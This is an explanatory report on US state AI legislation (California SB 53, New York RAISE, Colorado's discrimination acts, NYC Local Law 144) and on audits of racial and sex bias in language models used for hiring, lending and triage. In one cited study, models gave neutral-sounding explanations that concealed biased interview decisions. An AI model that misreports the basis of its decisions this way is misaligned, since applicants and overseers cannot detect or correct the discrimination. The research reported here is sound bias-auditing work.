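In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the senator that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he also insisted that any rules rest on empirical evidence, and there is little evidence about a disaster until one happens.

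The first International AI Safety Report said governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if a government waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

The Assembly committee quoted this passage in its analysis of SB 53 and acknowledged that, as of 2025, bias, workforce displacement, deepfakes and privacy violations had already had "real-world impacts". It called widespread harm from malicious actors or loss of human control "less-established", so a legislator going by the evidence alone would have started with bias.

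The sponsors repeatedly cited more risks than their bills covered. Gounardes and Bores promoted RAISE with a New York State Senate press release, *Sam Altman is Right*, that quotes a warning about "large-scale labour market impacts" along with biological attacks and loss of control. The release then describes the bill as dealing with severe risks such as bioweapons and automated crime. Similarly, in 2024 the Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from AI company employees about risks ranging "from the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction, then recommended the bill as a response to the extinction risk.

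A state has good reason to regulate catastrophe before it happens, because nobody can undo a pandemic or recall a stolen model. That does not explain why it would leave out bias, which is already causing harm and hardly raises the evidence dilemma. A drafter could answer that proven harms suit a different kind of law, because victims can sue and regulators can investigate. Bores took roughly this view in the Assembly debate. Asked why the bill would ignore a plane crash that killed 87 people when its threshold was 100, he said that ordinary liability law already dealt with harm after the fact, and that the bill was about the extreme cases for which developers had to plan.

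Job loss is harder to exclude on these grounds. A displaced worker usually has nobody to sue, and the evidence on large-scale displacement was incomplete in 2025, as it was for catastrophe. Waiting could be harmful here too, if many people lost their occupations before the state had any programme to help them.

The evidence dilemma is an argument for collecting information early, which is most of what SB 53 does. The California report compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it, and recommended disclosure so that the public would not depend on the companies' goodwill. It also noted that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the few months between its March 2025 draft and the final version. The same reasoning supports asking companies how AI is affecting their workforces, as Bores later proposed. But that requirement doesn't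 have to be in a frontier safety law, because employers of every kind have this information, not only AI developers.

### Burdening only a few companies

The drafters often pointed out that their bills would affect few companies. When Frazier asked what an AI developer in Iowa should think of SB 1047, Wiener answered that the bill almost certainly did not apply to anyone there, since it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly committee made the same point in 2024 and said the requirements were "not onerous". The AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act* explained that the New York bill's cost threshold and academic research exemption kept the burden on "the handful of firms capable of creating catastrophic harms". In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill to requiring seatbelts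 and airbags in a car and stressed that only the largest companies would need a safety plan.

Even the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank critical of RAISE, published modest estimates of the work needed to comply. The estimates, which came from several AI models, ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours per frontier company at first, or roughly one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. AEI took the wide spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be.

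The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that coverage under SB 53 should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because a small company could build a dangerous model. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The California report had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer for the same reason. SB 53 nonetheless kept its revenue threshold for large developers.

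Covering more harms does not by itself bring in more companies, so the cost to small companies is also a weaker reason for a narrow scope than it seems. California could have required the same few companies to publish the results of bias tests without adding any firms. The number would rise only if the law also bound the employers, landlords and lenders who use the models. A drafter who thinks they should be regulated has a good reason to write a second law, but that reason rests on who causes discrimination, and the cost to small companies is secondary.

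### What a legislature will pass

Bores thought that one comprehensive AI bill would be like "one economy bill". He told Tech Brew that the subject was too big and moved too fast, and that if legislators bundled everything into "one big, controversial, universal bill", they could end up with nothing on many issues. He also cited the California report's warning that governments had limited time to shape the technology.

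Bores's experience suggests how much work a single topic takes. He wrote a first draft of RAISE in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comments. He wrote a second version in December, published the bill in March 2025 after another round of comments, and amended it in May and June. Separate bills are also more practical in a state capital than in Washington. By his count, New York passed 774 laws in 2023 and Congress passed 27.

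The voting records at first seem to support him. RAISE passed the New York Senate almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that SB 53 passed its final vote in the California Senate by 29 to 8.

But SB 1047 was also narrow, at least in the harms it covered. It passed the Senate 32 to 1 on its first vote and had the support of almost 80% of Californians in polls Wiener cited, but it failed. Wiener attributes the different outcomes to the duties the bills imposed. SB 1047 "was a liability law", he said, and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 became a transparency law. It kept nearly the same list of harms but dropped the ban on unsafe releases, the shutdown requirement and the large penalties.

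Opponents kept pressing the drafters after the bills' list of harms was settled. During 2025, SB 53's drafters removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower section. San Francisco Public Press, which requested the legislature's correspondence on the bill, found that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors of RAISE complained of millions of dollars in lobbying against it. A month earlier, as Tech Brew reported, a political fund backed by technology investors had named the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, as its first target.

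A narrow scope also does not win over everyone who says they want one. Peter Salib's *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?* describes writers who accept that AI could cause large-scale disasters and agree that targeted rules are needed, but oppose each targeted bill when it appears. Salib's latest example was Frazier, who argued against RAISE.

The record indicates that a bill with light duties can pass. Neither Wiener nor Bores tried a bill with light duties and a longer list of harms, so whether one could have passed is unknown. Colorado passed a law on discrimination in 2024, but its later repeal shows how hard such a law can be to keep. Bores's fear of bundling is reasonable, but it is a political judgement.

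### The single-subject rule

Wiener and Bores based their case for a narrow scope on politics and timing. Many state constitutions also limit each bill to one subject, which would give drafters a convenient legal reason to leave discrimination and jobs out of a frontier law. The rule is meant to stop legislators from attaching an unpopular measure to a popular one, and to make a bill's subject clear from its title.

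California's constitution requires a statute to "embrace but one subject", which its title must express. Courts apply this rule loosely, accepting a bill if its parts are reasonably related to each other and to a common purpose. But in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the California Supreme Court rejected "fiscal affairs" as a single subject that could justify combining many unrelated changes in one bill.

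SB 53 shows how much one bill can cover. It added a chapter on frontier developers to the state's business code, a public computing project to the government code and whistleblower rights to the labour code. Its official title describes these as "relating to artificial intelligence". A duty to test frontier models for bias would have fitted at least as well as the computing project. A tax on AI companies to retrain truck drivers would have been easier to challenge, though a drafter could try to defend it as part of a single plan to manage AI's harms.

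New York's single-subject rule would not have constrained Bores and Gounardes, because it applies only to private and local bills, such as one that benefits a named person or a single town, and RAISE is a general law. Illinois drafters have more reason for caution, because their state constitution confines ordinary bills to one subject. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an act that combined measures on sex offenders, workplace eavesdropping and a fuel charge. The state had argued that they all concerned "public safety", but the court found that subject too broad. An Illinois drafter who wanted to cover bioweapons, biased hiring and layoffs in one bill would need a closer connection between them than harm to the public. The US Constitution has no such rule, so Congress can put frontier safety and layoff notices in the same bill.

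## How do laws on AI discrimination work, and how have they fared?

Wiener and Bores left discrimination to other bills, mostly automated-decision laws, which regulate software that helps make decisions about people. Only a few such laws exist. New York City has enforced one since 2023. Colorado passed a far more ambitious one in 2024 but replaced it before it applied to anyone.

Most of this software is much simpler than a frontier model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, describes tools that learn from past records and produce a score, classification or recommendation. Bias can enter through the records without anyone intending it. In 2015 Amazon gave up on automating its hiring after realising that its system was screening out women. The system had learned from ten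 years of CVs, mostly from men.

The committee also cites a 2019 study of software that identified patients at high risk of poor health. The software gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, and the software's scores reproduced that pattern. Deleting race from the data would not have prevented this, because the spending records already reflected the disparity.

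### What an automated-decision law requires

Suppose again that a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. Colorado's current law, SB 26-189, applies if the software processes personal data, its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, and the decision concerns a listed field such as employment, lending or housing. The law would cover a ranking that determines whom the retailer interviews. It would not cover a tool that summarises CVs for a manager, unless the tool also scored or recommended people. The law also excludes advertising, so it would not cover software that showed the retailer's job advert mostly to men.

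The vendor must give the retailer documentation on the tool's intended uses, known risks, limitations and types of training data. The retailer must tell applicants about the tool before using it, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. If the retailer rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask which product the retailer used and where the personal data came from.

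She can also correct false information, such as a wrong graduation date, but this right does not cover predictions or scores, so she could not demand a better ranking. She can ask for a human review as well. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output. But the retailer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company that rejects 50,000 people a year will probably argue that reviewing them all would not meet that standard.

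These rights help a person challenge a single decision, but a woman who uses them learns almost nothing about how the tool treats other women, which she would need to know to suspect discrimination. Impact assessments and bias audits are meant to provide that information, but SB 26-189 requires neither. In an impact assessment, the deployer writes down what the tool is for, what data it uses, whom it might harm and how to reduce the harm. In a bias audit, which is narrower, an auditor counts how often the tool selects members of each group.

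Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. If a company can fix a violation, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to do so before suing, but can skip this step if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the act but can still sue under older discrimination laws.

### Working through a bias audit

Suppose the ranking tool screens 100 men and 100 women and selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

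Auditors usually compare this ratio with the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employment tests. Under the guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially worse outcome for one group. The tool selected 42 women and would have needed to select 48 to meet the guideline.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because a tool that was equally likely to select men and women would produce a gap this large in only about one sample in 90. The ratio, however, ignores sample size. If the tool had selected six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be 0.67, which looks worse, but luck often produces a gap like that. If it had selected 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, which passes the guideline even though luck could hardly explain the gap. The 1978 guidelines warned about both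 situations, so 0.80 was never meant to be a strict cutoff.

A ratio of 0.70 means that women did worse in this sample, but it does not show why or prove that the tool broke the law. More of the men may have had experience the job requires, or the software may have marked women down for career breaks that have no bearing on the work. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to compare applicants with similar qualifications and check that the measure of qualifications is fair. The audit also doesn't isolate bias in the general-purpose model the vendor built on, because the vendor's instructions and data also affect the ranking.

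A good ratio proves even less. Suppose a first screen passes 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women. The ratio is high, at 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men. A tool that scored people at random would be useless, yet it would usually do very well in a large bias audit. This is a practical worry. The California committee recounts that the journalist Hilke Schellmann consistently got high scores from a hiring tool when she answered its prompt by reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

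### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best available test of mandatory bias audits. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

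Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.70 can publish the number and keep using the tool without violating the law. Embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits under other laws are meant to deter employers from using biased tools. The audit need not cover age or disability.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection also defined the covered tools narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the retailer's manager gives the software's score and an interview equal weight, the retailer can say the law does not apply.

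For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, using each site much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study could not establish that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law's definition didn't cover their tools because managers had enough say in the decisions. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law. An employer that gets a bad audit also has an incentive to decide that its tool isn't covered.

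In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff placed test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

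The department received only two complaints in a city with millions of workers, probably more because applicants know little about hiring software than because they are satisfied. It relied on complaints from people who had little chance of noticing a violation. The fine for a first violation is also at most $500, though each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation.

The two studies measured whether employers published documents and whether the city checked, but not whether hiring became fairer. Local Law 144 is therefore good evidence that a disclosure law with a loose definition and passive enforcement will produce few disclosures, but it doesn't show much about whether bias audits make hiring fairer when employers do them.

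### Does civil rights law already cover AI bias?

Opponents of new AI discrimination laws often say that discrimination is already illegal, whatever tool an employer uses. They are largely right about the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin, has no exception for software. Other federal laws cover discrimination based on age or disability, and discrimination in housing and credit.

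Intentional discrimination is the simplest case. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim, brought under existing law, that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

Most algorithmic discrimination happens without anyone writing a rule against a group such as women, so the important theory is disparate impact. Under this theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required high school diplomas and test scores for better-paid jobs, which excluded many Black workers, and it could not show that the requirements measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991.

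A woman rejected by the retailer's ranking tool would begin by showing that the tool caused a disparity, and the ratio of 0.70 would help her do so. The retailer could then defend the tool as job-related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps with a study showing that highly ranked recruits stayed longer or sold more. Even if that defense succeeded, she could win by identifying an equally effective alternative that disadvantaged women less and that the retailer had refused to adopt. This last step may be easier with software than with paper tests, because a vendor can train and compare many versions of a model.

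The theory has worked against an automated tool outside employment. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to change how it scored voucher holders.

But a plaintiff must first suspect the software. An applicant whom a ranking tool places 400th gets a polite email or no email at all, so she has less reason to suspect discrimination than someone whom a manager insults at an interview. She doesn't know the selection rates, and she usually can't get them until she has sued and defeated the employer's motion to dismiss. Notices and published audits are most useful before she sues. They add no new prohibition, but they help people find out that the existing ban on discrimination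 may apply.

It is also unclear how far the company that built the tool is responsible. Title VII binds employers, employment agencies and unions, and does not mention software vendors. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment platform. Every employer rejected him, and he sued Workday in 2023.

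In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in hiring decisions and did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to people aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had held back since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections over the relevant period.

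These two rulings established only that Mobley had described a valid claim and that other applicants could join the age case. They did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates, which the company denies. They are still a significant change for vendors, which could previously assume that only their customers would be sued. But reaching this point took more than two years, and a trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts.

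Meanwhile, the federal government stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified disparate effects in programmes that receive federal money.

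The 1991 statute remains in force, and workers can still sue. But rejected applicants, unlike the commission, cannot demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. Losing the commission's enforcement therefore matters more for discrimination by software than for most other kinds, because the evidence is in the company's computers. States can make up some of the loss. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used existing state consumer protection and lending laws to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that included unfair effects of its underwriting model on Black and Hispanic applicants.

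The argument that existing law is enough is therefore strong against a bill that merely declares biased AI illegal, but much weaker against one that requires companies to keep records, test their tools or tell people about them.

California and Illinois have built on their civil rights laws instead of creating a separate system for AI. Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated tools and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. The rules do not require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well, and what it did with the results. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that these rules are separate from the state's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on 1 January 2027.

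Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Under this standard, known as disparate impact, a worker need not prove intent. The law also prohibits using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits, and requires employers to disclose their use of AI. It covers only employment, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) contrasts with Colorado's wider list of decisions. But it writes disparate impact into state AI law just as federal agencies have abandoned the standard.

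### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's SB 24-205 went well beyond existing law by requiring developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law holds a company liable for harm it has caused. The Colorado act would also have required companies to look for problems in advance, and a company could have violated it by failing to do so.

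Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment when they first used a system and every year afterwards. Lowenstein Sandler adds that developers would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and their customers about discrimination risks they discovered. A company that followed the prescribed steps would have found it easier to prove that it took reasonable care.

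Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite disliking it. He worried that it might "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market", as News From The States reported, and asked legislators to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), he complained of a "complex compliance regime". In his signing statement, he also objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent. This was an odd description, since discrimination law had recognized disparate impact, which does not require intent, for half a century. But his objection anticipated the federal government's case against the act.

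The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their 2025 session. That May, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked for a delay until January 2027 in a letter that xAI (2026) later quoted in its lawsuit. All six were Democrats, so the pressure did not come only from industry or Washington. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) recounts that legislators postponed the act to 30 June 2026 in an August special session. Polis then convened a group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates, which proposed a replacement in March 2026.

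### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Equal Protection Clause, which limits governments' power to treat people differently by race or sex. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, four months after a presidential order directed it to challenge state AI laws.

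The Justice Department (2026) made two equal protection arguments. It argued that Colorado could not constitutionally require companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex. It also said the act's exception for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination permitted a favoured kind of discrimination.

The first argument has some force. To reduce a racial disparity, a vendor has to measure outcomes by race and change its model with race in mind. If it did that by adding points to one group's scores, it would be treating individuals differently because of race, and Title VII has prohibited that adjustment for employment tests since 1991. But a vendor can also reduce a disparity by dropping an irrelevant factor, such as an unexplained career break, for everyone. And if a state may not require companies to avoid unjustified disparities, the disparate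 impact rule that Congress wrote into Title VII is in doubt too. The attack on the diversity exception is more specific to Colorado, and legislators could have answered it by deleting a clause.

Weiser agreed to hold off enforcement and joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended them on 27 April. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the pause came about because the state was likely to replace the act and was not a ruling on the merits, so the court did not strike down the law.

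### The replacement

Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May and the Senate passed it six days later. Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond older discrimination law |
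| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice to people before a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Software's role in a covered decision | "Substantial factor" | More than a trivial factor |
| Banks and credit unions | Exemptions for many | No general exemption |
| Contracts that shift a company's own liability for discrimination | No rule | Void |

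Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that he invited more of the affected groups to negotiate the second and said he had never wanted to hurt AI. His co-sponsor, Senate President James Coleman, gave a personal reason for wanting a law. He once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later as James and got it. He wanted to make sure technology did not do the same thing.

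Coleman's story also shows a weakness in the new act. If software had rejected "Rashad", the act would now require the employer to tell him that it had used software. But he would still not learn that "James" would have done better, and the employer would not have to check for such a difference.

The privacy group EPIC objected to losing the duty of care, the risk programmes, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it also criticised the exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to sue under the act. Hospitals and other health care organisations, for example, are exempt from most of the act except when they make employment decisions. The 2024 act had not let individuals sue either.

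The law firm Goodwin is more optimistic. It notes that the new act covers more companies and more software than the old one, and argues that companies may test their tools anyway. When someone sues under Colorado's older discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. Each therefore has a reason to gather evidence that it was careful.

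Companies do have an incentive to test, but it depends on people suing, and people rarely sue over a disparity they can't see. Testing also creates a record that a plaintiff might later obtain, so a cautious company could decide not to test. That choice would have violated the 2024 act, but the new one lets companies take the risk.

Business and privacy groups still disagree over the details of Colorado's rules. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules in August, and an interim draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which the Chamber considered too vague to plan around.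 EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules the same day.

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the pause in the xAI case may outlast that date. The court's order also protects companies from enforcement under any replacement law that Colorado passed in the 2026 session, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline for that request at 11 June 2026. But the order, as Proskauer quotes it, gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the attorney general's rules, which are due by 1 January. On that reading, xAI could file as late as 29 January, and Colorado could not penalise anyone for violations in the act's first weeks, or perhaps months.

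## Could developers of frontier models be made responsible for bias?

Neither Colorado's law nor the frontier safety laws usually make the company that trained a language model responsible for bias in a hiring tool built on it. A legislature could change this by adding a duty on bias to a frontier safety law, but that would make sense only if developers can find and fix bias before anyone builds the model into a product. Recent experiments suggest that they can partly do this for one kind of bias, where a model treats identical people differently.

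### What recent audits found

Most audits of language models copy a method that economists use to study human employers. Researchers write two applications that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex, then compare the decisions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models by asking them whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job adverts. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women.

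Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps when they made the hiring task more realistic. In a simple test with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. The researchers then kept that instruction but added a company's name, location and culture description, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 points, consistently in favour of Black candidates and women. When asked to explain each decision, the models gave neutral-sounding reasons that did not reveal the bias.

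*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. The researchers gave each model two versions of every application, one with the applicant in a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and one in a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but only 34.0% of the same applications when the researchers changed the neighbourhood to a white one.

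Mistral-7B denied both versions of the applications at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little wrong. But among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it cited the vague reason "Other" for 51.3% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those from white ones. A denial for "Other" is hard to dispute because it gives the applicant nothing specific to correct, such as a wrong debt figure.

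The mortgage results may exaggerate what happens at a real lender. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage but left out credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with a full file. Agarwal and colleagues also note that lenders are more likely to use larger models.

Instructions against bias had inconsistent effects here too. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models.

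Some audits of newer models found no bias distinguishable from chance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They varied only the name and asked each model to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four applicants. They planned 36 comparisons, one or two of which would probably look significant by chance alone, and found no significant differences after correcting for this.

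In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain. None of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex in their main panel was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the same white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses, while another did so in 93%. But the opioid results were imprecise, and in a smaller study of four models, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

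In an earlier study, *EQUITRIAGE*, the same two researchers found more problems in emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care (Young and Matthews, 2026). Five models assessed 9,346 cases twice, once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman. Depending on the model, the urgency level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of the pairs. Many of these changes offset each other, but DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent than the man about twice as often as the reverse.

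Models can also show bias related to sexual orientation and gender identity, not just race and sex. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an audit by Omar and colleagues in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups with the same symptoms.

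### Why a model has no single bias score

The direction of a model's bias can depend on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. On average, every model estimated a higher salary for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Some of that gap arose because the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". By contrast, most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored women for interviews. An employer that used a model for both tasks could interview more women but offer them less money.

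Measures of bias can also give conflicting results for the same decisions. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 25 in group B are qualified. A screener that picks exactly those 75 people makes no errors, but its impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, far below the four-fifths guideline. To reach 0.80 without turning away anyone qualified, it would have to pick 15 unqualified people from group B.

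Real screeners make mistakes, so they can be fair or unfair in more ways than the perfect screener. The table compares the perfect screener with three others. The first two each pass 80% of the qualified people in both groups. The first is also equally reliable for both groups, because 80% of the people it passes from each group are qualified. The second wrongly passes the same share of unqualified people from each group. The third passes everyone who is qualified, and passes equal numbers from both groups.

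| Screener | People passed (A, B) | Share of unqualified people passed (A, B) | Share of passed people who are qualified (A, B) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50, 25 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0.50 |
| Equally reliable | 50, 25 | 20%, 7% | 80%, 80% | 0.50 |
| Equal error rates | 50, 35 | 20%, 20% | 80%, 57% | 0.70 |
| Equal selection rates | 50, 50 | 0%, 33% | 100%, 50% | 1.00 |

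No amount of engineering can remove this conflict while the screener still makes errors. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the screener passes, and *v* the share of passed people who are qualified. The screener passes *pt* qualified people, so it must also pass *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified ones. Dividing by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the rate at which it wrongly passes unqualified people:

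*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must also differ, unless the screener never passes an unqualified person. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this conflict between fairness criteria. Young and Matthews point out in their triage audit that it forces a system's designers to make a value judgement.

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a 2016 ProPublica investigation that found COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the recorded rates of reoffending differ between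 the groups.

The result also depends on who applies. The same perfect screener would have an impact ratio of 1.0 in a town where half of each group was qualified. The company that trained the underlying model sees neither town's applicants. It also does not know what the employer means by "qualified", and a screener that perfectly applies an unfair standard will be unfair.

Checking for bias in lending can require a lender's underwriting data and repayment records, which a model developer does not have. Under American fair lending law, a lender may charge one group more only if the difference reflects credit risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used an online lender's own records to test whether its prices met this standard. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. By this measure, the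 lender had charged Black borrowers too little for their risk compared with other racial groups, and men too little compared with women.

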